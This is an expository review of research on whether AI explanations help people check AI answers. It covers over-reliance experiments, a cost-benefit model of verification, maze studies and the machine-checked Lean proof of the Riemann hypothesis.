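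There is no sign in these figures that reading less made people worse at judging the verdicts. The group averages convert to a sensitivity ($d'$) of about 1.0 for all three groups, so the groups were about equally good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. But each person saw only four wrong verdicts, and the rationale group accepted slightly more of them than the group with only a restatement. The data could still be compatible with a ten-percentage-point increase in acceptance of wrong verdicts. People did not accept 64% of the wrong verdicts, but they did not necessarily detect an error each time, because "do more research" also covered mere doubt.

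The design pushed people towards the AI's output. In a trial run, Warren and colleagues asked participants whether each claim was true or false, with no time limit. People tended to read the documents and pay little attention to the AI. The researchers then asked instead whether participants would use the AI's verdict, and limited them to five minutes per claim. With these changes, two further trial participants focused more on the AI. How much people say they use an explanation therefore depends partly on whether they are asked to judge the claim or the AI.

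*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis that contains a later version of the study, adds a comparison of decisions with and without reported use of the evidence. People accepted the AI's verdict in 50% of the decisions for which they said they had used the evidence and in 64% of the others. The comparison does not separate right verdicts from wrong ones, so it cannot show whether reading the evidence protected people from the AI's errors or made them more cautious in general. People may also have used the evidence because they already doubted the AI. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

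The thesis renames the trust questionnaire a measure of "subjective reliance" but repeats the contradictory correlations between trust and acceptance without explaining them. Neither is therefore good evidence about whether people who trust an AI more also follow it more.

### Where reports and behaviour part

Participants in Warren and colleagues' study who saw a written rationale reported using the evidence about as often as those who didn't, or slightly more, even though far fewer of them opened all the documents. These measures differ somewhat, because a person who opened only one of two documents could honestly report using the evidence. The rationales also quoted the documents, so some people may have counted reading a quotation as using the evidence. Either way, a researcher who had only the self-reports would have missed the largest effect that the explanations had on behaviour.

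The ticks for "AI explanation" are also hard to take literally. People who saw only a restatement ticked that box for 34.4% of their decisions, although it only repeated information already on the screen. They rated its usefulness at 4.70 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 5.12 for the rationales and 4.98 for the uncertainty explanations. A middling or even fairly good rating may therefore be a poor measure of what an explanation contributed.

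Participants across all groups also rated explanations as more useful when the AI's verdict was correct (5.30) than when it was wrong (4.56). They seem to have given more credit to explanations that supported a verdict they were going to accept, though an explanation that exposes an error is arguably more useful.

In the experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues, by contrast, people apparently used the AI more than they reported. On the income task, participants with AI help were clearly more accurate than those without it. If only the minority who mentioned the AI had benefited, they should have been more accurate than the rest, but accuracy was about the same whether or not people mentioned it. Many who said they went by the data probably also considered the AI's prediction. Their comments were short, so leaving out the AI did not amount to denying that it influenced them.

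Alufaisan and colleagues also point out that participants did better when the AI was more accurate on the cases they received. This is weaker evidence that they used its predictions, because cases that are easy for an AI may also be easy for a person. Both scores would then rise together even if nobody looked at the predictions.

Participants who saw explanations mentioned using the AI more often than those who saw only predictions, but the researchers found no evidence that the explanations made them follow it more often. Among people whose comments the researchers could classify, 45% of those with explanations mentioned using the AI, compared with 28% of those without. That is a difference of 13 people, which could just about be due to chance. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups.

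The contract study also lets us compare whether people say highlights help with whether they do better with them. Under the original labels, participants judged 34.2% of the 73 statements correctly, about what guessing among three options would give. But the labels turned out to be doubtful. One of the researchers reviewed 29 of the statements and changed 11 labels, which raised the participants' score on those 29 from 34.9% to 79.4%. The higher score is probably too generous, because the researcher changed a label only when a participant had disagreed with it and had reasoned the same way as the researcher. The true figure likely lies between the two.

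A larger experiment in the same study gives better evidence about the highlights. Separate groups of 35 to 40 people judged contracts, with up to seven minutes per statement. When the AI was right, people who saw highlights answered correctly 87.0% of the time, compared with 84.2% in the most similar group without them. When the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 14.8% of the time, compared with 26.9% in that group. This drop amounts to roughly three decisions, because each group probably saw only about 25 wrong AI answers. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues conclude only that the highlights did not reliably reduce either kind of mistaken reliance and sometimes increased it.

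The participants may still have been right that the highlights helped them find the relevant passage. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues think the AI often located the right part of the contract but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Highlights can therefore help people search even when they are a poor guide to whether the answer is right. If people mainly want highlights for searching, the highlights need not come from the model's inner workings. The researchers suggest testing them against a much simpler method, which marks where the contract uses the same words as the statement.

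Self-reports are most useful for learning which uses exist and what people want. For example, several of Warren and colleagues' participants described guessing at the quality of an anonymous document from whether it contained statistics, which nobody could have inferred from acceptance rates alone. Self-reports are much weaker evidence of how often something happens, because people have to notice it, remember it and think it worth mentioning. They are weaker still as evidence of what caused a decision, because a person can sincerely name the data as the reason for an answer they would not have given without the AI.

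### An instruction hidden in the explanation

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, set out to compare explanation formats and ended up asking whether people read the explanations at all. Participants saw a table of data about a university student, including grades, credits and unpaid fees, and predicted whether the student would graduate or drop out. They then saw the AI's suggestion, which in most groups came with an explanation of which facts counted for and against it, and made a final choice. Each participant did this for 15 students, and the AI was right about 11 of them.

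The second round of the study used written explanations and bar charts. In one of the explanations, the researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong option, which contradicted both the data and the AI's suggestion. Among participants who passed an ordinary attention check in the final questionnaire, 87% did not follow the hidden instruction.

Few people acted on the instruction hidden in the explanation, but this doesn't show how many people read explanations when they are in doubt. Spillner and colleagues at first thought that almost nobody had taken the task seriously, but they later changed their minds. The test was on the easiest of the 15 cases, and the AI's suggestion matched the first choice of everyone who took it, so people had little reason to look for more information. The researchers also concede that they hid the instruction too well. Some people may have read it and ignored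 it because it asked them to give an answer they knew was wrong.

The time people spent is better evidence on that point because it covers all the cases. In 44.8% of them, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation. When the AI agreed with them, they took about half as long to make their final choice as when it disagreed. Compared with no explanation, highlights in the data table nearly doubled the time, bar charts tripled it and written text quadrupled it, although all three contained the same information.

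People can miss errors if they save their attention for disagreements, sensible as that seems, because people and AI systems often make the same mistakes. When a person's first answer is wrong and the AI repeats it, the agreement looks reassuring, so the person pays the least attention to the explanation just when a careful reading might have revealed the problem.

Even when the AI disagreed with participants, spending more time on the explanation did not clearly lead to better decisions. Overall, participants switched to the AI's answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong. Written explanations, which took longest to read, made people much more likely to switch. Among participants with no AI experience, those who saw written explanations switched to right suggestions 76.7% of the time and to wrong ones 73.3% of the time. They had apparently read enough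 to be persuaded, but the text barely helped them tell good advice from bad. People with AI experience were better at telling them apart with the same texts, switching to right suggestions 51.1% of the time and to wrong ones 36.9% of the time. These subgroups are small, and the researchers looked at them only after seeing the data, so the contrast needs a separate test.

Participants who spent under two seconds on the final choice were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those who spent more than 20 seconds. Spillner and colleagues take the accuracy of the fast decisions as a sign that people often got what they needed from a glance. They may be right, but people probably also spent longer on students who were harder to judge, so the figures do not show that reading an explanation is useless or harmful.

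### Learning as a sign of attention

*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) tested whether people think about explanations by measuring what they learn from them. People who think about an explanation should remember some of it and do better on a later question about the same fact. Participants saw pictures and descriptions of two meals and chose which contained more carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre. Each question depended on one of eight facts, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat. There were three questions for each fact. The first tested what participants already knew, the second came with some form of help, and the third, which had no help, tested what they had learned.

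To measure the change, Gajos and Mamykina compared the share of correct answers before and after:

$$c = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\text{after} - \text{before}}{1 - \text{before}} & \text{if the score rose} \\[2ex] \dfrac{\text{after} - \text{before}}{\text{before}} & \text{if the score fell} \end{cases}$$

If the score stayed the same, $c$ is zero. A person who goes from 50% to 75% correct has made half of the possible improvement, so $c$ is 0.5. Each person received each kind of help on only two or three facts, so individual scores are very coarse and only the averages mean much.

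For some facts, all participants learned only whether their answer was correct. For others, they also read a one-sentence explanation after answering. Both were comparisons for a third kind of help, which came from a simulated AI and differed between the experiments.

| Help from the simulated AI | Learning with the AI | Learning with correctness feedback only | Learning with feedback and explanation |
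|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation shown at once (251 people) | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation (268 people) | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| Explanation without a recommendation (221 people) | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

In all three experiments, the AI helped people answer the question in front of them. But when it gave a recommendation with an explanation, they learned no more than from being told "Correct" or "Not quite". The same explanations did teach people something when they came as feedback, so the explanations themselves were not the problem. In the third experiment, people also learned when the AI showed only the explanation and left them to work out which meal it supported. Repeating that experiment with new participants led to the same conclusions.

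Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people who have a recommendation do not need to think about the explanation, while people without one must use it to reach an answer. The second experiment fits this interpretation especially well, because participants often corrected their first answers after seeing the recommendation but seem to have retained little of the reason for the correction. In the third experiment, people who said they enjoyed thinking hard learned more from the explanations alone (0.388) than those who enjoyed it less (0.255).

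Other differences between the experiments could account for part of the result. Green arrows pointed to the recommended meal when the screen showed a recommendation, but to the explanation when it didn't, which may have drawn people's attention to the explanation. The direct comparison between explanations with and without a recommendation is also between separate experiments, and the participants were mostly unpaid volunteers in the first two and mostly paid workers in the third. Recruitment is a less likely cause, though, because the repeat of the third experiment used only volunteers.

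Learning is only an indirect sign of checking. Someone who already knows that avocados are fatty can quickly confirm the AI's answer without learning anything, while someone who doesn't know it can learn it only by believing the AI, because the screen offers nothing to check it against. The simulated AI was always right, so believing it did no harm. If the AI had sometimes given false explanations, the people who read most attentively might also have learned the most falsehoods. Testing this would require a study that includes some wrong explanations. Gajos and Mamykina say it is an open question how AI errors affect people who see only explanations.

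## Why are some AI answers cheap to check and others costly?

Someone who doesn't know whether avocados are fatty cannot check an AI's claim about them on a screen that only repeats the claim. In a general theory of this kind of difficulty, Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Otherwise, the person can trust the AI blindly or solve the case alone, and neither makes the pair perform better than the stronger of the two would alone.

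Part of the theory is close to arithmetic. If the AI is at least as accurate as the person, the two together can be more accurate than the AI alone only if the person corrects more wrong answers than they replace right ones with wrong ones. An explanation cannot help them do this if it doesn't help the person tell right answers from wrong ones. The theory also makes the bolder claim that hints about the AI's reasoning rarely help enough, so an explanation has to come close to settling whether the answer is right.

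### Slow to solve, quick to check

One puzzle has 20 points on a page, some of them joined by lines. The task is to colour each point red, green or blue so that no line joins two points of the same colour. There are about 3.5 billion ways to colour the points, and finding one that works can take a long search. But anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each line once.

This puzzle is NP-complete. The time needed to solve such problems probably grows exponentially with their size, but a proposed solution can be checked quickly. Fok and Weld compare them with a maze in which an AI reports whether a route leads from the entrance to the exit. A person who is told only "yes" has to solve the maze to check the answer. If the AI also draws its path, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. The comparison is loose because a computer can solve a maze quickly, but for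 a person, solving a maze is much harder than checking a path.

A valid path proves that the answer "yes" is right, but a path that goes through a wall doesn't prove it wrong, because another path may exist.

If the AI draws only 90% of the path, the person has to find the rest alone. Fok and Weld expect this to be good enough for complementary performance, because an explanation only has to make checking easy and can leave some of it to the person. That seems plausible if the missing stretch has few branches, but they did not test it.

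Fok and Weld expect a different result when the maze has three exits and the question is which has the shortest route. If the AI draws a path to one exit, the person can confirm that the path is valid but learns nothing about the other two exits. Drawing the shortest path to all three would make the lengths easy to compare, and they predict that this would solve the problem. It would in a maze without loops, where only one route leads to each exit. In a maze with loops, the person would still have to search for shorter routes or take the AI's word that there are none.

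The remaining two cases both use highlighted text, which makes one answer very easy to check and barely helps with the other. In the first, the AI gives Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace and highlights the words in a biography that name the town. If the reader trusts the biography, those few words are enough to confirm the answer. The second is the film review in which the AI highlights the praise but not the damning conclusion. No single passage establishes whether a review is positive, so the reader has to read the rest of it, which amounts to doing the whole task themselves.

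### What raises the cost

Fok and Weld cite 1986 work by the psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis, who studied a similar question in groups of people. They found that to solve a mathematical problem, a group needs only one member who has the right answer and can demonstrate it to the others. For this to work, the group needs a shared language or mathematics and enough information. The other members must know enough to recognise a correct solution, and the one who has it needs the ability, motivation and time to show them.

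AI explanations often fail to help people who lack the background knowledge needed to use them. Even a drawn maze path helps only people who know that paths may not cross walls. A display that marks a dark area on a prostate scan helps someone who knows where the prostate lies and that dark areas can indicate a tumour. A patient without this knowledge would have to learn it first, and so may be unable to make a check that takes a radiologist a moment.

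Answers take longer to check when the evidence is scattered. The contract task of Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues is another one-sided check. A highlighted clause could quickly confirm that an agreement allows something, but confirming that the agreement does not mention a subject takes much longer, because no single passage can prove that something is missing.

Explanations can also mislead by giving a plausible reason for a wrong answer, like the praise in the film review, or a bad reason for a right one, as when an AI correctly diagnoses lung cancer but highlights a mark outside the lung. According to Fok and Weld, people who see feature-based explanations often take agreement with their own intuition as confirmation and explain away any conflict with it.

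Some answers can't be verified when the decision is made because the outcome depends partly on chance. If 30% of defendants with a certain profile reoffend, an AI that predicts "will not reoffend" for all of them is right 70% of the time. If nothing in the case files distinguishes the defendants who will reoffend from those who won't, no explanation drawn from the files can show which predictions are wrong.

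### Twenty-nine settings

The evidence for the theory comes from the 29 earlier settings, of which only five clearly showed complementary performance thanks to explanations. Fok and Weld judged that the explanation allowed verification in those five and in none of the others. Here are the settings grouped by the kind of explanation, with "unclear" for the three in which people also reached complementary performance without one:

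| Explanation | Settings | Allowed verification | Complementary performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important words or data (feature-based) | 18 | 0 | 0 (1 unclear) |
| Image maps or similar examples | 3 | 0 | 0 (1 unclear) |
| Written rationale | 5 | 2 | 2 (1 unclear) |
| Interactive rationale | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Drawn maze path | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If verifiability had nothing to do with success, the chance of the five successes landing on exactly those five settings would be 1 in 118,755, so coincidence is not a serious explanation for the match. A bigger worry is that Fok and Weld judged verifiability themselves, after the studies had reported their results, and some of the judgments look as if they could have gone either way. For example, two studies had people answer multiple-choice questions about long texts with the help of written arguments. In the table, the arguments count as verifiable in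 the successful study, where people could interact with the AI, and as unverifiable in the failed study, where they could not. Being able to ask questions may well make checking easier, but knowing the results would also make anyone more inclined to conclude that it does.

The settings also differ in other ways that could explain the results. The five successes all involve puzzles or questions with definite answers. At least six of the 21 clear failures concern future events, such as share prices, loan defaults or reoffending, where chance limits how much any explanation can help. In several others, the AI was far more accurate than the people, so a person working with the AI could not easily do better than the AI alone. A better test would measure how quickly and accurately people can judge answers with each explanation before measuring team performance. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026)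 does part of this by directly measuring whether a justification helps people judge if an answer is correct.

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) reject the claim that explanations have to be verifiable to be useful. They argue that an explanation can contain information about the right answer and can also help people make better use of the case in front of them, and that verifiability captures only the first of these. They reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, one of the settings that Fok and Weld mark as unverifiable. Highlights raised accuracy by 10 percentage points compared with the AI's prediction alone, and examples of similar reviews raised it by 8.

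So explanations can improve decisions without allowing verification. But highlighting random words, which gives no information about whether a review is fake, also raised accuracy, by 7 points. The uncertainty range for random highlights (3 to 10 points) overlaps with the range for real ones (7 to 13). Most of the gain probably came from people following the AI more often, which helped because the AI was much better at the task than they were. Fok and Weld accept that explanations can have this effect, and it cannot make a person and an AI together more accurate than the AI alone. Their theory looks fairly strong as an account of complementary performance, but it doesn't cover every way an explanation can improve accuracy.

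### When is a check worth its cost?

People may leave an answer unchecked even when they could check it. Vasconcelos and colleagues treat checking as a choice, though people may not be aware of making it. They can accept the AI's answer with almost no effort, verify it, or do the task alone. Each option has drawbacks, mainly the time and mental effort it takes, and benefits, such as money, a good result or the fun of solving a puzzle. An explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes checking easy enough to be worth doing instead of accepting the answer.

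From this account, they predicted that explanations would reduce over-reliance more on harder tasks, that easy-to-understand explanations would reduce it more than difficult ones, and that people would over-rely less when a right answer paid more. They tested these predictions with mazes.

The account may also explain earlier failures. Reading a written argument about a passage can take about as much effort as reading the passage, and guessing the calories of each ingredient in a photo of a meal is about as hard as guessing the total. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspect that, in the experiments by Bansal and others, judging whether a review was positive was too easy to need help, while the arguments about law school questions were too complicated to provide it. This is reasonable, but they already knew the results. Researchers can make almost any failure fit the account by deciding afterwards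 that the task was too easy or the explanation too hard, so they need to measure separately how much effort each takes.

A small model shows how the costs and benefits interact. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. A right final answer is worth $B$ and a wrong one is worth nothing. The AI is right with probability $p$. A check costs $k$, detects a wrong answer with probability $d$ and never leads the person to reject a right one. If the person detects an error, they solve the case alone, which costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $s$. The average value of each option is then:

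$$\text{accept: } pB \qquad \text{solve alone: } sB - c \qquad \text{check: } pB + (1-p)\,d\,(sB - c) - k$$

Checking beats accepting when

$$k < (1-p)\,d\,(sB - c)$$

The right-hand side multiplies the chance that the AI is wrong by the chance of noticing and by the value of solving the case alone. With $B = 10$, $p = 0.8$, $d = 1$, $s = 0.85$ and $c = 3$, solving alone is worth 5.5, and checking is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.2 × 5.5 = 1.1. If the AI's accuracy rises to 95%, the limit falls to about 0.28. The next table also covers less accurate AI systems, for which checking has to beat solving alone:

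| AI accuracy | Best option without checking | Value of that option | Most that a check may cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Solve alone | 5.5 | 0.45 |
| 50% | Solve alone | 5.5 | 2.25 |
| 80% | Accept | 8.0 | 1.10 |
| 95% | Accept | 9.5 | 0.28 |
| 99% | Accept | 9.9 | 0.06 |

When the AI is nearly always wrong, a person usually spends effort checking its answer and then has to solve the case anyway. Most checks find no error when the AI is nearly always right. At 80% accuracy, a person has to check five answers on average to find one error, and at 95% they have to check 20.

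A better AI can therefore leave more errors in the final decisions. Suppose a check takes 1 unit of effort. With the 80% accurate AI, the person checks everything, finds all the errors and solves those cases with 85% accuracy, so 3% of the final answers are wrong. With the 95% accurate AI, checking is no longer worth the effort, so the person accepts everything and 5% of the final answers are wrong. The person is still better off overall because the effort saved outweighs the extra errors, but their over-reliance rate has risen from 0% to 100%.

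The model also reproduces the prediction about harder tasks. In the example with the 80% AI, a person without a drawn path can check only by solving the maze, which is worth 5.5, so they accept the AI's answer for 8. If a drawn path cuts the cost of a check to 0.5, checking is worth 8.6 and is the best choice. In a very easy maze, with $s = 1$ and $c = 0.5$, solving alone is worth 9.5. The person would then catch the AI's errors without an explanation, so adding one could not reduce over-reliance. At the other extreme, if solving costs 8.5, a person who finds an error gains nothing by replacing the answer, so even a check with a very low cost isn't worth it.

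This last result depends on the assumption that wrong answers do no harm. If each wrong answer also causes damage worth 30, the limit for the 95% AI in the original example rises from 0.28 to 1.55. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models a related choice, in which readers of research can verify a finding, trust it or ignore it. Verifying beats trusting only if the chance that the finding is wrong is greater than the cost of verifying divided by the damage from a wrong finding. If verifying costs a tenth of the damage, readers should stop verifying once findings are more than 90% reliable.

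People's reports of their own habits fit this picture reasonably well. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a study of people who use language models, 38% said they always verify the output, 51% selectively and 11% never. A quarter said they decide based on the likely consequences of an error. One checked "if it really has to be correct", for example for a university essay. The 38% is self-reported, so it is only a rough guide to how often people really check. In the survey behind *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), one respondent wrote that having to check "seems to defeat the purpose of AI". Another wanted to know how often AI is wrong, which is the number $1-p$ that the model assumes is known.

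Reviewers who underestimate how often an AI makes mistakes can check too little and miss errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with an AI reviewer that could look up lines in companies' financial statements to check another AI's drafts. When 30% of drafts contained errors but the researchers told the reviewer that only 3% did, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft than when it knew the true rate, and errors got through in 22.5% of the drafts instead of none. With accurate information, the reviewer checked more as errors became more common, though it did not follow the paper's formula for the best choice. People may behave differently because, unlike AI reviewers, they get tired and bored.

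In the same experiment, the detection rate depended on the number of lookups, so a single rate $d$ is a simplification. The reviewer caught 32% of the errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The first lookup was by far the most productive, because the reviewer often chose a line that looked suspicious. A checker with little time may do better with a brief look in the right place than with a full check or none.

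### A proof too long to read

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Reading it at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days.

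Checking the proof by machine takes minutes. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one program accepted the full exported proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. A second, independently written program took about 28 minutes on 80 threads. Like the finished colouring of the 20 points, the proof is a certificate, but finding it took more than a century and a half.

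A program can confirm only that the proof establishes the formal statement at its head. People still have to decide whether that statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. In ordinary notation, it reads:

$$\text{if } \zeta(s) = 0,\quad s \neq -2, -4, -6, \dots \quad \text{and} \quad s \neq 1, \quad \text{then } \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Here $\zeta$ is the Riemann zeta function, $s$ is a complex number and $\operatorname{Re}(s)$ is its real part. The statement is short, but it relies on a formal definition of the zeta function. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how mathematicians added the function and the Riemann hypothesis to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, well before anyone had a proof. Experts could therefore examine the statement without knowing what an AI would later do with it.

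Small slips in a formal statement can change its meaning completely. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem says that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n$ is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a version stated for natural numbers has the solution $a = b = c = 0$. The post also examines 290 AI-generated results that OpenAI published with Lean code, and finds that in about 38 the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the code could easily have assumed it.

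Some theorem statements are long. For an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the definitions needed to state the theorem take up about 5,600 lines, and the post's writer had met nobody who claimed to have checked all of the important ones. In such cases, most of the work of verification moves from the proof to the statement.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified Alpöge's proof the day after its release. Experts had vetted the statement, dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the one in Mathlib. Several checking programs had then accepted the proof. Using more than one protects against errors in any single program. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in such checkers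 earlier that year. Breitner responded by writing a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

Few of the decisions in experiments on AI advice could be checked by a program. Nobody has formally defined what makes a hotel review fake or a defendant safe to release, so a program would have nothing to compare the AI's answer with.

Even for the Riemann hypothesis, the check shows that the result is true but doesn't help people understand why. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran his own successful check and began a guide for human readers with the help of several AI models. Two days after the proof appeared, the guide was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove outright.

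## What happens when researchers change the cost of checking?

Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments with 731 paid online workers to test the idea that people choose whether to check an AI's answer. They varied how much effort checking took and how much workers earned for a right answer, then measured how often workers accepted the AI's mistakes.

### The maze task

Participants saw a maze with a starting point and four possible exits, and had to find the one exit they could reach. Easy mazes had 10 squares a side, medium ones 25 and hard ones 50. A larger maze takes more effort to search, but one exit is still clearly right.

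The researchers first had six online workers try the mazes without help. They kept an easy maze only if all six solved it, and a medium or hard maze only if at least one did not.

The researchers simulated the AI, choosing its answers in advance. It was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only its suggested exit, while others also saw its path to that exit drawn on the maze. The path went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong and never when it was right, so anyone who saw the path cross a wall could safely reject the answer.

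Participants practised alone and then with the AI, and learned after each practice maze whether they were right. They got no feedback in the main part. People given easy or medium mazes judged 30, including six where the AI was wrong. People given hard mazes judged half as many because each one took longer.

### Larger mazes

Study 1 had 340 participants. Half saw drawn paths and half saw only the suggested exit. Within each half, 85 people worked on easy and medium mazes and 85 on hard ones.

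The paper shows the raw over-reliance rates only in charts, and its tables list coefficients from a statistical model. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *When Do XAI Methods Work?*, a workshop paper on the same experiment, repeat the analysis with another statistical method and get similar coefficients. Their appendix describes a logistic model, so the coefficients are differences in log-odds:

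$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the probability that a person accepts a wrong answer. For hard mazes, the appendix puts the log-odds at 0.69 without a drawn path, and the path lowers them by 1.68. Converted back into probabilities, that is 67% without the path and 27% with it, for a typical participant and a typical maze. The next table gives the same conversion for each size, along with the differences from the main paper. The raw averages may be somewhat different, because people and mazes vary.

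| Maze | Wrong answers accepted, suggestion only | Wrong answers accepted, drawn path | Difference in log-odds (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| Medium | 20% | 9% | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| Hard | 67% | 27% | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |

Only the interval for hard mazes excludes zero. The estimate for these mazes, 1.74, means the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 5.7 times as high without the path (interval 2.4 to 15.8). An online summary of Vasconcelos and colleagues' paper reports this as a drop of 1.74 percentage points, which makes a large effect look negligible.

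On easy mazes, people almost never accepted a wrong answer, so the path had almost no errors to prevent. This fits the cost-benefit account, in which people solve easy mazes themselves, but no explanation could have shown much benefit there. On medium mazes, the path may well have helped, since the estimated rate of accepting wrong answers fell by half and the interval includes effects as large as the one on hard mazes. The researchers do not report a direct test of whether the path helped more as the mazes grew, and the intervals are too wide to tell on the log-odds scale. In percentage points, the estimated reduction was zero on easy mazes, about 10 on medium ones and about 40 on hard ones.

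In an unplanned analysis of the hard mazes, people who saw the path also gave more right answers overall. Suspicion alone doesn't explain this, because the AI was right 80% of the time, so rejecting more of its suggestions at random would probably have lowered their accuracy.

It is less clear that people were choosing whether to check. Someone who searches a hard maze, gets lost and accepts the AI's exit has over-relied, even though they tried to check. A drawn path makes a check more likely to succeed, and it may also make people more willing to try one. Study 1 cannot separate these two effects.

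### Harder and easier explanations

In Study 2, the researchers replaced the drawn path with written directions such as "left, up, right, up", with one word for each step. The directions describe the same route, but the reader has to trace it through the maze to see whether it crosses a wall. They recruited 170 new people for this version and compared them with the 170 who had seen drawn paths in Study 1.

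On both medium and hard mazes, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were about five times as high with written directions as with drawn paths (log-odds difference 1.63 on both; 0.56 to 2.78 on medium mazes, 0.69 to 2.57 on hard ones). In a further analysis, people with written directions did not differ from people who saw only the suggestion, at any maze size. So on hard mazes, putting the path into words removed its benefit. The written directions also didn't noticeably increase over-reliance, which is some evidence against the idea that people trust an AI more whenever it offers an explanation.

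The two groups took part at different times, so the researchers did not randomly assign people to drawn or written paths. This is probably a minor weakness, because they used the same recruitment rules for both groups and the difference in results is large.

For hard mazes, Study 3 explored how far over-reliance could fall if the explanation made mistakes very obvious. Sixteen people saw a new display in which the path stopped after it crossed a wall, and 15 saw another in which the path continued but turned blue after the wall. Those who saw the blue path accepted none of the wrong answers.

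With so few participants, an observed rate of 0% is still compatible with up to about 18% of people accepting at least one wrong answer in such a test. The path that stopped after the wall reduced over-reliance compared with the suggestion alone (3.34, interval 1.31 to 5.36), but it was not clearly better than the ordinary drawn path (1.48, interval −0.49 to 3.60).

The model estimates a difference of 39.8 between the ordinary path and the blue one, with an interval from 3.8 to 152. The size of this difference means very little, because the log-odds of 0% are minus infinity. The coefficients cannot be percentage points, since no rate can fall by 152 points.

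The bigger limitation is that the change of colour reveals the mistake. A program that can mark where a path crosses a wall has already detected the error and could withdraw the answer. Study 3 shows that people will reject an answer when they can plainly see it is wrong, even if solving the problem themselves would be hard, but few real AI systems can provide explanations that make errors this visible.

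### Paying for right answers

Changing how much people earn is a cleaner test of whether they choose to check, because the maze and the explanation stay the same. In Study 4, 114 people worked on hard mazes, half of them with drawn paths. Each person earned 1 cent per right answer in one half of the experiment and 50 cents in the other, in random order.

People accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned more for each right answer. The difference in log-odds was 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46), so the odds of accepting a wrong answer were about 2.5 times as high at 1 cent as at 50 cents. Someone who accepted half of the AI's wrong answers at 1 cent would accept about 28% of them at 50 cents. Drawn paths also reduced over-reliance (2.47, 1.72 to 3.36), which repeats the main result of Study 1 with new participants.

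The contrast in pay was very large. The better-paid half contained about eight mazes, so a participant could earn about $4 from it, as much as the base pay for a whole session in the other studies. Each participant also worked at both rates, which may have made 50 cents feel especially generous. The researchers chose this design because people judge gains against a reference point, but a constant bonus could have a smaller effect. They do not report whether the bonus had a different effect with and without drawn paths, so participants may have put some of the extra effort into solving mazes on their own.

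In a 2023 article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, Vasconcelos describes the bonus as a stand-in for other benefits, such as making a task more engaging. The comparison is plausible, but the experiment tested only the effect of money.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show mathematically why low pay can lead even a well-informed person to accept too much. In their model, a person either accepts the AI's answer or solves the case alone, with no separate option of checking. A right answer earns $\gamma$, a wrong one costs $\beta$, and solving alone takes effort worth $\lambda$. If the AI is right with probability $P_{AI}$ and the person with probability $P_H$, accepting is the better choice when

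$$P_{AI} \ge P_H - \frac{\lambda}{\gamma + \beta}$$

Suppose a right answer pays 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and avoiding the effort of solving the problem is worth 1 penny to the person. Someone who is right 80% of the time should accept the answers of any AI that is right at least 63% of the time. If the reward rises to 60 pence, the AI has to be right at least 78% of the time. The person gains from accepting a less accurate AI's answers only because doing so saves them effort.

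To offset this, Holstein and colleagues propose an extra payment, $\theta$, for people who solve a case alone and get it right. The condition for accepting becomes

$$P_{AI} \ge P_H + \frac{\theta P_H - \lambda}{\gamma + \beta}$$

In the example, a bonus of 1.25 pence would exactly offset the effort. A much larger bonus would lead people to work alone even when the AI is better.

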